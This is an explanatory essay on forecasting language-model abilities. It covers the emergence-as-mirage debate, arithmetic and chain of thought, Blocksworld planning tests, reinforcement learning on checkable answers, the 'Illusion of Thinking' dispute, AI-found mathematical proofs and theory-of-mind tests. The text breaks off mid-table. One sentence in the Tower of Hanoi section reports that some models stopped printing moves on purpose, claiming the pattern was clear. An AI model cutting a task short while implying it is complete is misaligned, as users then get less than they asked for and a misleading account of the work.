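Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is five tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is p⁵, while the average number of wrong tokens is 5 × (1 − p).

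| p | Whole answer right | Wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.03% | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 0.05 |

When p rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the model makes 1.5 fewer mistakes per answer, but its score for complete answers rises by only three percentage points. When p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, it makes two fewer mistakes per answer, and the score rises by 56 points. The skill improves steadily, but the all-or-nothing score makes it seem to appear late and suddenly.

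Small tests make this worse. At p = 0.2, a model would average fewer than one correct answer in 2,000, so it would almost certainly score zero on a test of a few hundred problems. Testing only a few large models adds to the effect. OpenAI's GPT-3 series had no models between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so any change between those sizes had to look like a single step.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they marked whole answers as right or wrong, they saw the familiar sharp rise in accuracy on answers of four or five digits. They then marked the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens one has to add, delete or replace to reach the right answer. On this measure the models improved smoothly with size. With many more test problems, they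 also found that even the smallest model got whole answers right more often than chance. Accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as the formula predicts.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that other claims of emergence also depended on how answers were scored. More than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed for BIG-Bench tasks appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and multiple-choice grade, neither of which gives partial credit. The team also produced an apparent emergent ability in small image-processing networks by counting an image as reconstructed only if the error fell below a cutoff. Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that bigger models perform better but that there was no evidence of a whole greater than its parts.

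*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) had already reported that the probability GPT-3 models gave to correct sums improved steadily with size. It also describes "phases of learning". When asked for the first and second presidents of the United States, the smallest models did not seem to understand the question. Larger models answered "George Washington" to both, and only even larger models got both right. Average performance can therefore improve smoothly while the answers to a particular question go through qualitatively different stages.

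Wei and colleagues had raised the problem of exact-match scoring a year before the reply. They thought it was at best part of the explanation, because models' scores also jump on multiple-choice tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues claim to have shown that some reported cases of emergence are artefacts, but not to have ruled emergence out. They also admit that their independence assumption is false, and four models are not many for judging whether a curve is smooth.

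A rough calculation from OpenAI's 2020 figures suggests that all-or-nothing marking explains only part of the jump in two-digit addition. The calculation assumes that every answer has three digits and that the model gets each one right or wrong independently, so the success rate per digit is the cube root of the score. This assumption favors the mirage explanation, because about half the answers have only one or two digits. The rate per digit is 45% at 2.7 billion parameters, 49% at 6.7 billion, 82% at 13 billion and 100% at 175 billion. It rises more gradually than the original scores of 9%, 12%, 56% and 100%, but it still jumps when the model roughly doubles in size from 6.7 to 13 billion parameters.

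An invoice with one wrong digit is wrong, so a customer may reasonably care only about exact answers. Scores that give partial credit are better for anticipating progress. A forecaster who wants to know when models will be useful needs both kinds of score.

### Jumps that survive a change of marking

Other scientists told Quanta Magazine that the paper did not fully dispel the idea of emergence, and later experiments support their view. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than thirty models from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They compared the models by pretraining loss (average error at predicting that text) instead of by size. Models with the same loss scored about the same on twelve tests, whether they had reached that loss with more parameters or more data.

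On eight of the tests, scores improved from the beginning as loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. The four were MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects), a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, a set of school maths word problems, and its Chinese translation.

Du and colleagues then checked whether the marking had produced the flat stretch. For the two exams, they measured the probability the models gave to the right option. They also used the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, so lower is better. A model that gives each of four options 25% scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. Models that had not reached the threshold did no better than 0.75. The answer to an exam question is a single letter, so mistakes cannot accumulate across tokens as they do in a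 long sum.

This is good evidence that some thresholds are real, but not direct evidence about arithmetic. None of the twelve tests consists of plain arithmetic, and Du and colleagues did not repeat the check on the word problems, where only an exact final answer counted. The 2.2 figure also depends on the text and tokens they used. They warn that larger scales will not necessarily bring new tipping points.

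Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, studied the range where scores stay flat as models grow. They tested 56 public models on six multiple-choice tests, including a version of the BIG-Bench arithmetic test, and grouped the questions by how well the weaker models did on them. On easy questions, models first got better with scale, then worse, then better again. On hard questions, they first got worse and then better. The two trends roughly cancelled out until models began to improve steadily on the easy questions, and at about that point the overall score started to rise sharply.

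One of their examples shows how a better model can do worse. An exam question asks for the end of the sentence "The second law of thermodynamics tells us that heat doesn't flow from…". The right answer is "cold to hot without external energy". On average, small models gave it a probability of 18%, less than a blind guess would. They gave 29% to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right if the question did not contain "doesn't". A model that has learned some physics but overlooks the negation will do worse than one that has learned nothing.

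Part of the pattern may come from how Wu and Lo sorted the questions. They defined hard questions as those on which the weaker models did badly, so those models' scores on them were bound to look poor compared with later results. Still, their findings partly support both sides. Under a score that gives partial credit, the jump disappeared on a test of questions in Persian, but scores on arithmetic and MMLU still rose sharply.

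Wu and Lo also used the pattern for prediction. They fitted separate curves to the easy and hard questions, using only models from before the jump, and averaged them. On arithmetic, this predicted the faster improvement that a standard S-shaped curve missed. But they chose the curves' shapes after seeing the pattern, so it remains to be seen how well the method works on future jumps. The method is also hard to extend to tasks where the model writes its own answer, as GPT-3 did with its sums.

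Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues that abilities emerge from the interaction of very many simple parts, as in other complex systems in nature, and that nobody can derive them from the behaviour of single artificial neurons. He thinks disputes about marking and loss thresholds miss the point. His description may be right, but a forecaster still has to work out which abilities will come next.

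### What either side can tell a forecaster

If Schaeffer and colleagues are right about a given ability, a fine enough measurement should detect it in today's models. If a model gets 30% of the tokens right where last year's got 20%, there is a trend to extrapolate, even if both models fail every complete problem. This supports the view that scale will produce the missing ability, but only where such a trend exists.

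If the thresholds are instead real, an ability that has stayed at the level of guessing may appear with another tenfold increase in scale, or may never appear through scale alone. Word in Context seemed to be a task that scale alone wouldn't improve, but another tenfold increase was enough. The earlier scores would have been flat in either case, so flat scores aren't evidence that a jump is coming.

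Both sides' results show that some abilities arrive as models grow, but both sides studied abilities that larger models had already shown. Their results therefore don't support the claim, sometimes made by citing emergence, that any missing ability will appear with enough scale. To expect that a missing ability will appear, one also needs a reason to think it resembles the abilities they studied.

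### Multiplication and written steps

Language models can now do short sums almost perfectly. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) tested four openly available models, which had only been pretrained, on simple addition and subtraction. Both Llama 3 models from Meta, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, got every problem right. The other two, with 7 and 9 billion parameters, scored between 98.5% and 99.5%. The networks process different digit positions along partly separate pathways, even when a number such as 147 is a single token.

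The smaller Llama has less than a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters, but its training took more computation because it used more text. A common estimate of training computation is 6 × parameters × tokens. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 7 × 10²³ operations for the 8-billion-parameter model, about twice the figure for GPT-3.

In *Faith and Fate* (2023), however, Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time, and that its accuracy fell towards zero as the numbers grew by another digit or two. They also trained GPT-3 on a very large set of multiplications, after which it was nearly perfect on problems of the sizes in its training data but failed on longer ones. They concluded that the models had learned to recognise pieces of calculations they had seen, without learning a procedure that works for numbers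 of any length.

One reason is how the network computes. A transformer passes its input through a stack of layers, 96 of them in the full GPT-3. Each layer does many computations in parallel but can use only results from the layers below it, so a step that needs another step's result has to happen in a higher layer. Wei and colleagues remark that a task with *l* sequential steps might therefore need a network whose depth grows in proportion to *l*. But developers fix the number of layers before training, so a model can carry out only a limited number of sequential steps in a single pass, however hard the problem is.

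The product of 47 and 68 is 3,196. Without written working, a model has to produce this answer from left to right, starting with the 3. It can get the 3 from a rough estimate, since 50 × 70 is 3,500. The next digit, 1, is much harder. The model has to add the 3 in 376 (47 × 8) to the 8 in 2,820 (47 × 60), which makes 11, and check that nothing carries over from the column to the right. So before it can write the 1, it must find four single-digit products, deal with their carries and add up the columns, all while holding the intermediate results in its internal activity.

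With written working, the same problem becomes a series of small ones:

1. 7 × 8 = 56, so write 6 and carry 5.
2. 4 × 8 = 32, and 32 + 5 = 37, so 47 × 8 = 376.
3. 7 × 6 = 42, so write 2 and carry 4.
4. 4 × 6 = 24, and 24 + 4 = 28, so 47 × 60 = 2,820.
5. 376 + 2,820 = 3,196.

Each line needs only a fact from the multiplication table and a short sum. The model can read its earlier lines, and each new token gets a fresh pass through all the layers, so the calculation can go on until the context window is full. A chain of thought therefore adds computing power as well as making the answer easier to follow. In 2023 the computer scientists William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved more generally that letting a transformer of fixed depth write intermediate steps enlarges the class of problems it can solve.

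Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes n² single-digit products, so 4 for two digits and 25 for five. As the numbers get longer, the work soon exceeds what a network can do in one pass. Correct digits at either end of the answer can give a misleading impression of skill. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic* (2024) found that two Llama 2 models confidently gave the correct first digit of 592 × 392 without any working. They could have got it by estimating, since 600 × 400 is 240,000, which starts with the same digit.

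Writing out intermediate steps can also make up for a lot of scale. Wei and colleagues report that researchers trained LaMDA models of different sizes to write out intermediate results while adding eight-digit numbers. Doing so began to help at 40 million parameters, in a model trained with about 1/3,500 as much computation as GPT-3. The comparison is uneven because that model had been trained on the task and GPT-3 had not, but the difference in computation is very large.

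Errors accumulate when a model works step by step. If each step is right 99% of the time, a 100-step calculation is right only about 37% of the time. The mirage argument rests on the same formula, but here the low score reflects real errors rather than the scoring method, because one wrong carry spoils everything that depends on it.

### Why ordinary training misses the method

Limited depth is only part of the explanation. Computer scientists have long known how to build shallow circuits that multiply, provided the circuits get wider as the numbers get longer. A transformer with few layers could in principle multiply numbers of a fixed length in one pass.

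Bai and colleagues, in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), showed that it can in practice too. They trained small transformers to multiply pairs of four-digit numbers without writing out the steps. With ordinary training, the models got fewer than 1% of the answers right, and increasing the number of layers from two to twelve did not help. They then tried implicit chain of thought, a method that starts training with the steps written out and gradually removes them. A two-layer model trained this way got essentially all the answers right.

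Bai and colleagues compared the inner workings of both kinds of network. The successful one computed products of pairs of digits early, stored them, and retrieved them when a later digit of the answer needed them. The one with ordinary training never formed these long-distance connections. It learned a partial solution that worked for the easy digits at the ends of the answer, and more training did not move it past this solution. When they added a training signal that made the model keep track of a running sum, a two-layer model reached 99% without training on written steps.

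So a small network could hold the method, but ordinary training did not find it. A better training signal fixed this in a network far smaller than GPT-2. Twelve layers is tiny, and a much larger model might find the method through pretraining alone, but training it would take far more compute.

Developers mostly took the simpler approach of letting models write out their steps. In September 2024, Yuntian Deng, one of Bai's co-authors, compared GPT-4o with o1 on multiplication. GPT-4o struggled with numbers longer than about four digits, while o1 did reasonably well up to about nine. Tools then removed the practical problem, since a short program can multiply much longer numbers exactly. The answer can still be wrong if the model copies a number incorrectly or doesn't call the program.

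Arithmetic therefore supports different readings of the expectation depending on the type of problem. Short addition and subtraction are among the clearest successes for the strict reading, since GPT-3's accuracy on two-digit addition rose from 4.5% to 100% through size alone, and later models do well with pretraining alone. The strict reading did badly on long multiplication. GPT-4 had somewhere between 25 and 130 times GPT-3's training computation and still got two in five three-digit products wrong. Written working, better training signals and tools closed that gap. The broad reading covers these remedies if dated to 2022, but not if dated to 2019. The loose reading fits the whole record, because none of the remedies needed a new principle of learning.

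## Multi-step reasoning and planning

In competition mathematics and in planning, the solver has to find the steps as well as carry them out, unlike a pupil doing long multiplication, who follows a procedure that someone else worked out. In 2021 most researchers thought language models were many years from doing this well.

### A forecast that missed by three years

MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best models once scored about 5%, is also hard for people. Its creators found that a computer science PhD student who did not especially like mathematics solved about 40% of the problems, while a three-time International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist solved 90%.

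*AI Forecasting: One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) reviews a contest to forecast progress on four benchmarks, including MATH. Steinhardt's research group, which had released MATH, set up the contest in August 2021, when the best score on MATH was 6.9%. Professional forecasters competing for $5,000 per question predicted scores of 12.7% in June 2022 and just over 50% in 2025. Steinhardt thought the 2025 figure was surprisingly high, but Google's model Minerva reached 50.3% on the day the first forecast came due. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, to predict the score in 2026. Minerva's score was already at about the 75th percentile of that prediction.

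One commenter on Steinhardt's post suggested that everyone had been so wrong because researchers had tried only a couple of models on MATH, none of them with written steps, so the low scores were little evidence of what a better set-up could do. Progress on MATH was faster than expected, but progress on a benchmark of images altered to fool the model was somewhat slower.

The forecasters soon adjusted their forecasts. Steinhardt reports in *AI Forecasting: Two Years In* (2023) that the best score in June 2023 was 69.6%, slightly below the middle of his revised forecast. The forecasting site Metaculus settled Barnett's question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021) at 94.8% on 1 January 2025.

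Minerva was no larger than its predecessor, PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters and scored 8.8% on MATH. Google continued PaLM's pretraining on scientific papers and web pages full of mathematics, which raised the score to 33.6%. The rest of the gain came from having the model solve each problem many times and taking the most common final answer. So the forecasters underestimated how much an existing model could improve with better data and more computation at the time of use.

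### Stacking blocks

The best-known claim that language models cannot plan comes from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University. Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues published *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan* in 2022 and extended the tests over the next two years. Their main test is Blocksworld, a puzzle that AI researchers have used for decades. A robot hand moves blocks one at a time and can't move a block that has another on top of it. For example, block C might sit on block A while block B stands alone, and the goal is to have A on B. The plan is to unstack C from A, put C down, pick up A and stack it on B. The model receives the rules in English, and a program checks whether its plan is legal and reaches the goal.

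GPT-4 solved about 35% of the problems, most of which had only four or five blocks. In a small comparison, 78% of 50 people produced a valid plan.

The group then disguised the problems by giving the actions and the facts about the blocks irrelevant names. In this version, called "Mystery Blocksworld", the actions have names such as "attack" and "feast". The rules have the same structure, so a conventional planning program solves both versions equally well. GPT-4 solved fewer than 5% of the disguised problems, even with an example in the prompt. Kambhampati took this as evidence that the model was retrieving something similar to plans it had read rather than working out what each action would do. He recommended letting language models propose plans and having a separate program check them.

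The disguise shows that GPT-4 relied heavily on familiar words. It is weaker evidence about planning in general, because words like "feast" would also distract a person, and the human volunteers saw only the plain version. But a planner that fails whenever the vocabulary changes is of little use in an unfamiliar situation, so the criticism was fair for the models of the time.

### Showing the working

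In January 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google published *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave models eight solved word problems followed by a new one from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems that take between two and eight steps. In one solved problem, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The ordinary prompt gives only the answer, 11, while the chain-of-thought prompt first includes the steps that two cans of three make six balls and that five plus six is eleven.

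| Model | Parameters | Answer only | With written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| GPT-3, instruction-tuned | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3, instruction-tuned | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |

The small models did slightly worse with the new prompt because they wrote fluent steps that didn't follow from one another. The large models' steps were often sound, and each one gave the model another pass through the network, as in multiplication. The benefits of scale and the new prompt therefore depended on each other. Making PaLM almost seventy times larger raised its score by 13 points without written steps and by 53 points with them.

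Chain-of-thought prompting did much less for planning. In *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (2024), Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati gave models worked solutions to problems in Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle. The examples helped a lot only when they were very similar to the problem being solved, and accuracy fell as the stacks grew taller than those in the examples. The models had learned to imitate the worked solutions instead of learning to find solutions themselves.

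### One step of training on checkable answers

Reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check makes a model better at reasoning, which prompting cannot do. OpenAI's o1 made this kind of training famous in September 2024, but OpenAI published little about its method. The Chinese company DeepSeek published much more in January 2025, in *DeepSeek-R1*, and its training step is simple enough to follow by hand.

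1. The program takes a problem with a known answer, and the model writes several attempts at it, say eight, each with its own chain of thought.
2. The program compares the final answers with the known one and gives each attempt a 1 or a 0. Suppose two of the eight are right.
3. It calculates how each attempt did relative to the group: (score − average) ÷ standard deviation. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.
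4. It adjusts the parameters so that every token in the correct attempts becomes a little more likely, and every token in the wrong ones a little less likely. A limit on the size of the change stops the model from lurching towards a single lucky answer.

Then it repeats this thousands of times with other problems. Nobody grades the individual steps. If a correct attempt contains a pointless detour, training reinforces the detour too, but over many problems the habits that lead to right answers become more common. DeepSeek's model started writing longer solutions, checking its work and going back when something looked wrong, though it had seen no examples of this at that stage of its training. Its score on AIME, an American competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 71%.

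When all eight attempts are right, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. The same happens when all eight are wrong, which is why early models gained so little from this kind of training.

Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tested o1-preview, the first public version, within days of its release.

| Model | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.5% | under 5% |
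| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 62.6% | under 5% |
| o1-mini | 56.6% | 19.1% |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% |

The comparison between GPT-4o and o1-preview is the most useful one here because both were built from the same base model. More pretraining had improved Llama's results somewhat on the plain version of the task and hardly at all on the disguised version.

The group still found a good deal to criticise. o1-preview solved 37% of the problems when they replaced the misleading words with random strings of letters, and 24% of problems that needed plans of 20 to 40 steps. Given problems with no solution, it recognised this only 27% of the time and produced an unworkable plan about half the time. A conventional planner solved all the standard problems in about a quarter of a second each, at almost no cost. These are real weaknesses in o1-preview as a tool, but they are much less severe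 than the original claim.

In late 2025, *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp) compared three reasoning models with LAMA, a strong conventional planner, on problems from an international planning competition. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved about as many problems as LAMA. All three language models solved fewer problems when the names in them were disguised, though the drop was smaller than in earlier studies.

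### Does the training add anything?

Yue, Chen and colleagues gave a deflationary account of these gains in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They suspected that the base model could already find the solutions, and that training mainly made it find them sooner. To test this, they gave both versions of a model many attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. This measure is called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

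pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A hypothetical test has two problems, A and B. The base model solves A 30% of the time and B 2% of the time. After training, it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B.

| | Average with 1 attempt | Average with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 16% | over 99% |
| After training | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is nearly three times as good on the first attempt, but it can no longer find one solution that the base model could find.

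Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them with tens or hundreds. The base models also gave a fairly high probability to the solutions that the trained models wrote, so they could already produce them before the training. When the researchers instead trained a small model on solutions written by a stronger one, it solved problems that its base model could not.

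One objection is that a model with hundreds of attempts can get the right answer by luck. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues read some of the base models' solutions to hard problems and found valid reasoning among them, and programming tests are much harder to pass by guessing. But Wen and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on AIME problems and counted an attempt only if another model also judged its reasoning to be correct. On that measure, the trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts.

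Another objection is that the training runs were short. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a mixture of mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. The trained model reliably solved some of the puzzles that the base model failed however many attempts it had. Gains were largest where the base model had been weakest. On some mathematics tests, where the base model was already strong, the researchers saw much the same narrowing as Yue and colleagues.

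In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun and colleagues (2025) built families of programming problems that their base model never solved in a large number of attempts. Rewarding only complete solutions would have taught it nothing, so at first they gave partial credit for each test a program passed. After they switched to rewarding only complete solutions, the model's score stayed near zero for a long time, then rose steeply, in some families to almost 100%. Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught a model a set of invented operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two of the operations. The model could then also solve problems that combined more than two, which it had not practised.

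Yue and colleagues' result seems to hold for many ordinary training runs, but not as a limit on the method. How much the distinction matters also depends on the length of the task. Suppose a proof takes twenty steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the proof about once in a million attempts. If training raises the rate per step to 95%, it will succeed more than a third of the time. The base model could already produce every step, and so in a sense the whole proof, but in practice nobody could have got the proof out of it. Training that only makes existing steps more likely can therefore produce what is, for a user, a new ability.

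### "The Illusion of Thinking"

"The Illusion of Thinking", a June 2025 paper by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, was widely cited by critics of language models. To avoid test problems that might have leaked into training data, it used four puzzles whose difficulty could be raised gradually. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten. The other puzzles were a game of jumping checkers, a river crossing with a small boat, and a version of Blocksworld. A simulator checked every move.

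"The Illusion of Thinking" compared reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with ordinary versions of the same models on a set of puzzles. The ordinary versions did as well or better on the easiest puzzles, and the reasoning models were more accurate on harder ones. Beyond a certain puzzle size, every model's accuracy fell to zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, this happened at roughly eight to ten disks. Just before that point, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they were far from their length limit. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt hardly helped.

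The quickest reply was Alex Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed the model Claude Opus as co-author. He wrote it partly as a joke and later acknowledged errors in it, but two of its points deserved an answer. First, models had to print every move, and some stopped on purpose, writing that the pattern was clear. When he instead asked for a short program that prints the moves, models did well at fifteen disks. Second, Apple's river crossing has no solution for six or more pairs of travellers if the boat holds three, but Apple counted the models' failures on these impossible puzzles as failures of reasoning.

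The point about the river crossing is correct, but the point about length explains less than it seems to. The ten-disk solution takes 1,023 moves, or some 10,000 tokens at about ten tokens a move, and Apple allowed 64,000. The limit would begin to matter at around thirteen disks, after the models had already failed. Accumulating errors are a better explanation, since a model that gets 99.9% of moves right has only a 36% chance of completing all 1,023. But accumulating errors don't explain the shorter chains of thought.

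*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela et al., 2025) reran Apple's river-crossing and Tower of Hanoi puzzles. When the river crossings were solvable, the models solved them with more than a hundred pairs. They still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they had to produce only a few moves at a time. So Apple had found a real weakness in the Tower of Hanoi, but its river-crossing result was an artefact of using unsolvable puzzles.

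That November, Meyerson and colleagues described a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with twenty disks, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. They used a cheap model without special reasoning training, told it the strategy, asked it for one move at a time and took a vote over repeated answers. The improvement came from the harness around the model, so the result doesn't show that a model can carry out a long plan by itself. But it suggests that a collapse at ten disks is a poor guide to what people can get such models to do.

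### From the olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

A month after Apple's paper, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Both models solved five of the six problems, writing proofs in ordinary English within the contestants' time limit. A year earlier, DeepMind's best systems had earned a silver-medal score, but people had first translated the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took days. Around the start of 2022, two AI safety researchers had estimated the chance of an AI winning gold by 2025. Paul Christiano said 8%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky said at least 16%.

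By May 2026, exam-style tests had little left to measure. In a newsletter that month, listed on Epoch AI's *AI in math* page, Greg Burnham wrote that a new reasoning benchmark would have to give up at least one of four properties: it is text-only, it is short, it is easy to grade, and human experts do better on it than the models.

Unsolved problems became the new test. In May, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. On 1 August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) reported results on long-standing problems in fields from coding theory to quantum complexity.

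On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. The proof is also written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

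It is less clear how independently the model found the result. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that it launched the effort after hearing rumours that two of the prize problems had been solved, and that its agents needed about 88 hours. By then, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked on the problem for almost a year, with much help from AI models, and had made their breakthrough in August. Buckmaster complained that OpenAI had started only after hearing about their work. Even a rumour helps a solver, because it suggests that the problem can now be solved. But AI did much of the work in both efforts.

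The next release looked more like mass production. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 results from about 4,000 open problems that OpenAI gave its model. Of these results, 63% are full solutions and 27% settle special cases. Only about a fifth are counterexamples, so the model was mostly proving or disproving general statements by argument. OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs within days and repaired fourteen, which the paper describes as normal for research mathematics. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. That is little computation per success, although the model failed on about nine problems in ten.

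On 20 November Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof, in 17 million lines of Lean, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 statement about a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the code states the hypothesis correctly and that the proof is correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independently written checkers had accepted it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, lists the checks on all 175,187 modules of the proof.

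*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky at length. He points out that for decades people had named this problem in advance as the sign of very capable AI. After the proof, a sceptic could no longer say that AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to suit it. A week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof around 2035. Yudkowsky thinks the same methods should make AI very good at anything one can definitely test. Mathematics is the best case for that claim, since a proof checker can mark any number of attempts consistently. Success in mathematics is weaker evidence about work where nobody can write such a checker.

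These proofs also don't settle the dispute about what reinforcement learning adds. Outsiders know little about how the companies trained the models, and nobody can give a base model enough attempts at the Riemann hypothesis to see whether it would find a proof.

### Old idea or new?

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) calls reasoning models a new class of AI system, but the methods behind them are much older. Ronald Williams published the basic rule for making rewarded actions more likely in 1992. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength at Go with only wins and losses as its reward, and a win can be checked as easily as the answer to a sum. That same year, Ling, Yogatama and colleagues trained a network to write out its reasoning on algebra problems before answering. In early 2022, Zelikman and colleagues combined these ideas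 by having a language model write solutions, keeping the ones that ended in the right answer, and training the model on those.

DeepSeek's account is also evidence that the improvement did not come from a clever trick. The company tried scoring individual steps and searching through trees of partial solutions, but neither worked well enough to keep. It succeeded with the simple method on a strong base model. Applying the same training directly to a much smaller model gave clearly worse results than training that model on solutions written by R1.

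So the idea was mostly old, which favours the broad reading even with the date set at 2019. This success is less impressive for forecasters than it sounds, because "reinforcement learning" covered hundreds of methods in 2019, and most of them never did much for language models. A forecaster could have been right that known methods would be enough without knowing which one to fund.

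## Theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want and know. No test can settle whether a model has it in the way a proof checker can settle whether a model has proved a theorem. Psychologists often test children with a false-belief story. Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Ann moves the ball to a box. The psychologist then asks the child where Sally will look for the ball when she comes back.

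A child who says "in the box" is only reporting where the ball is. To say "in the basket", the child has to set that knowledge aside and reason from what Sally saw. Children usually start to answer correctly at about four.

### Failure, success and a transparent bag

In *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (October 2022), Sap, Le Bras and colleagues reported that GPT-3 was poor at this. They used ToMi, a set of computer-generated stories like Sally's, with two possible answers to each question. Given a few solved examples, the largest GPT-3 correctly answered 90–100% of the questions about where objects were, but at most 60% of those about where people thought they were. Smaller versions never got above 55%, and guessing would give 50%. On a test of everyday motives and reactions, GPT-3 scored more than 30 points below people. Told that Aubrey babysat Tracey's children to earn extra money, for example,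 it predicted that Tracey would want to save up for a vacation. Because size had helped so little, Sap and colleagues doubted that scale alone was the best route to socially aware systems.

A few months later, Michal Kosinski of Stanford University reported almost the opposite in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023). He gave 40 false-belief tasks to a series of models. The first GPT-3 solved about 40%, GPT-3.5 solved 90% and GPT-4 solved 95%. He suggested that the ability had emerged as a by-product of better language skills.

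In one of his stories, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before, can't see inside, and reads the label. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that she would believe the bag contained chocolate. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) made small changes to the story so that Sam should no longer believe this.

| Change to the story | Probability GPT-3.5 gave to "chocolate" |
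|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her it is popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

In another story, John puts a cat in a basket, and Mark moves it to a box while John is out. Ullman asked where Mark thinks the cat is. GPT-3.5 assigned a 99% probability to the basket, although Mark had moved the cat himself.

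As with Marcus's common-sense prompts, the two sides disagreed about how much a few well-chosen failures can prove. Ullman compared GPT-3.5 to a machine that gets a hundred easy multiplications right but fails completely on 213 × 261, which nobody would say had learned 99% of multiplication. Kosinski objected that Ullman had altered only two of the 40 tasks, and that a model might fail simply because it didn't understand transparency.

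Even so, Kosinski made the test much harder for the final version, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024). Each task now had eight scenarios. One was the false-belief story, three were controls in which the person should believe the truth (for instance, because she looks inside the bag), and the other four repeated these with the objects swapped. He asked two questions about each scenario and counted a task as solved only if the model got all 16 right.

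| Model | First version | With revised stories and controls |
|---|---|---|
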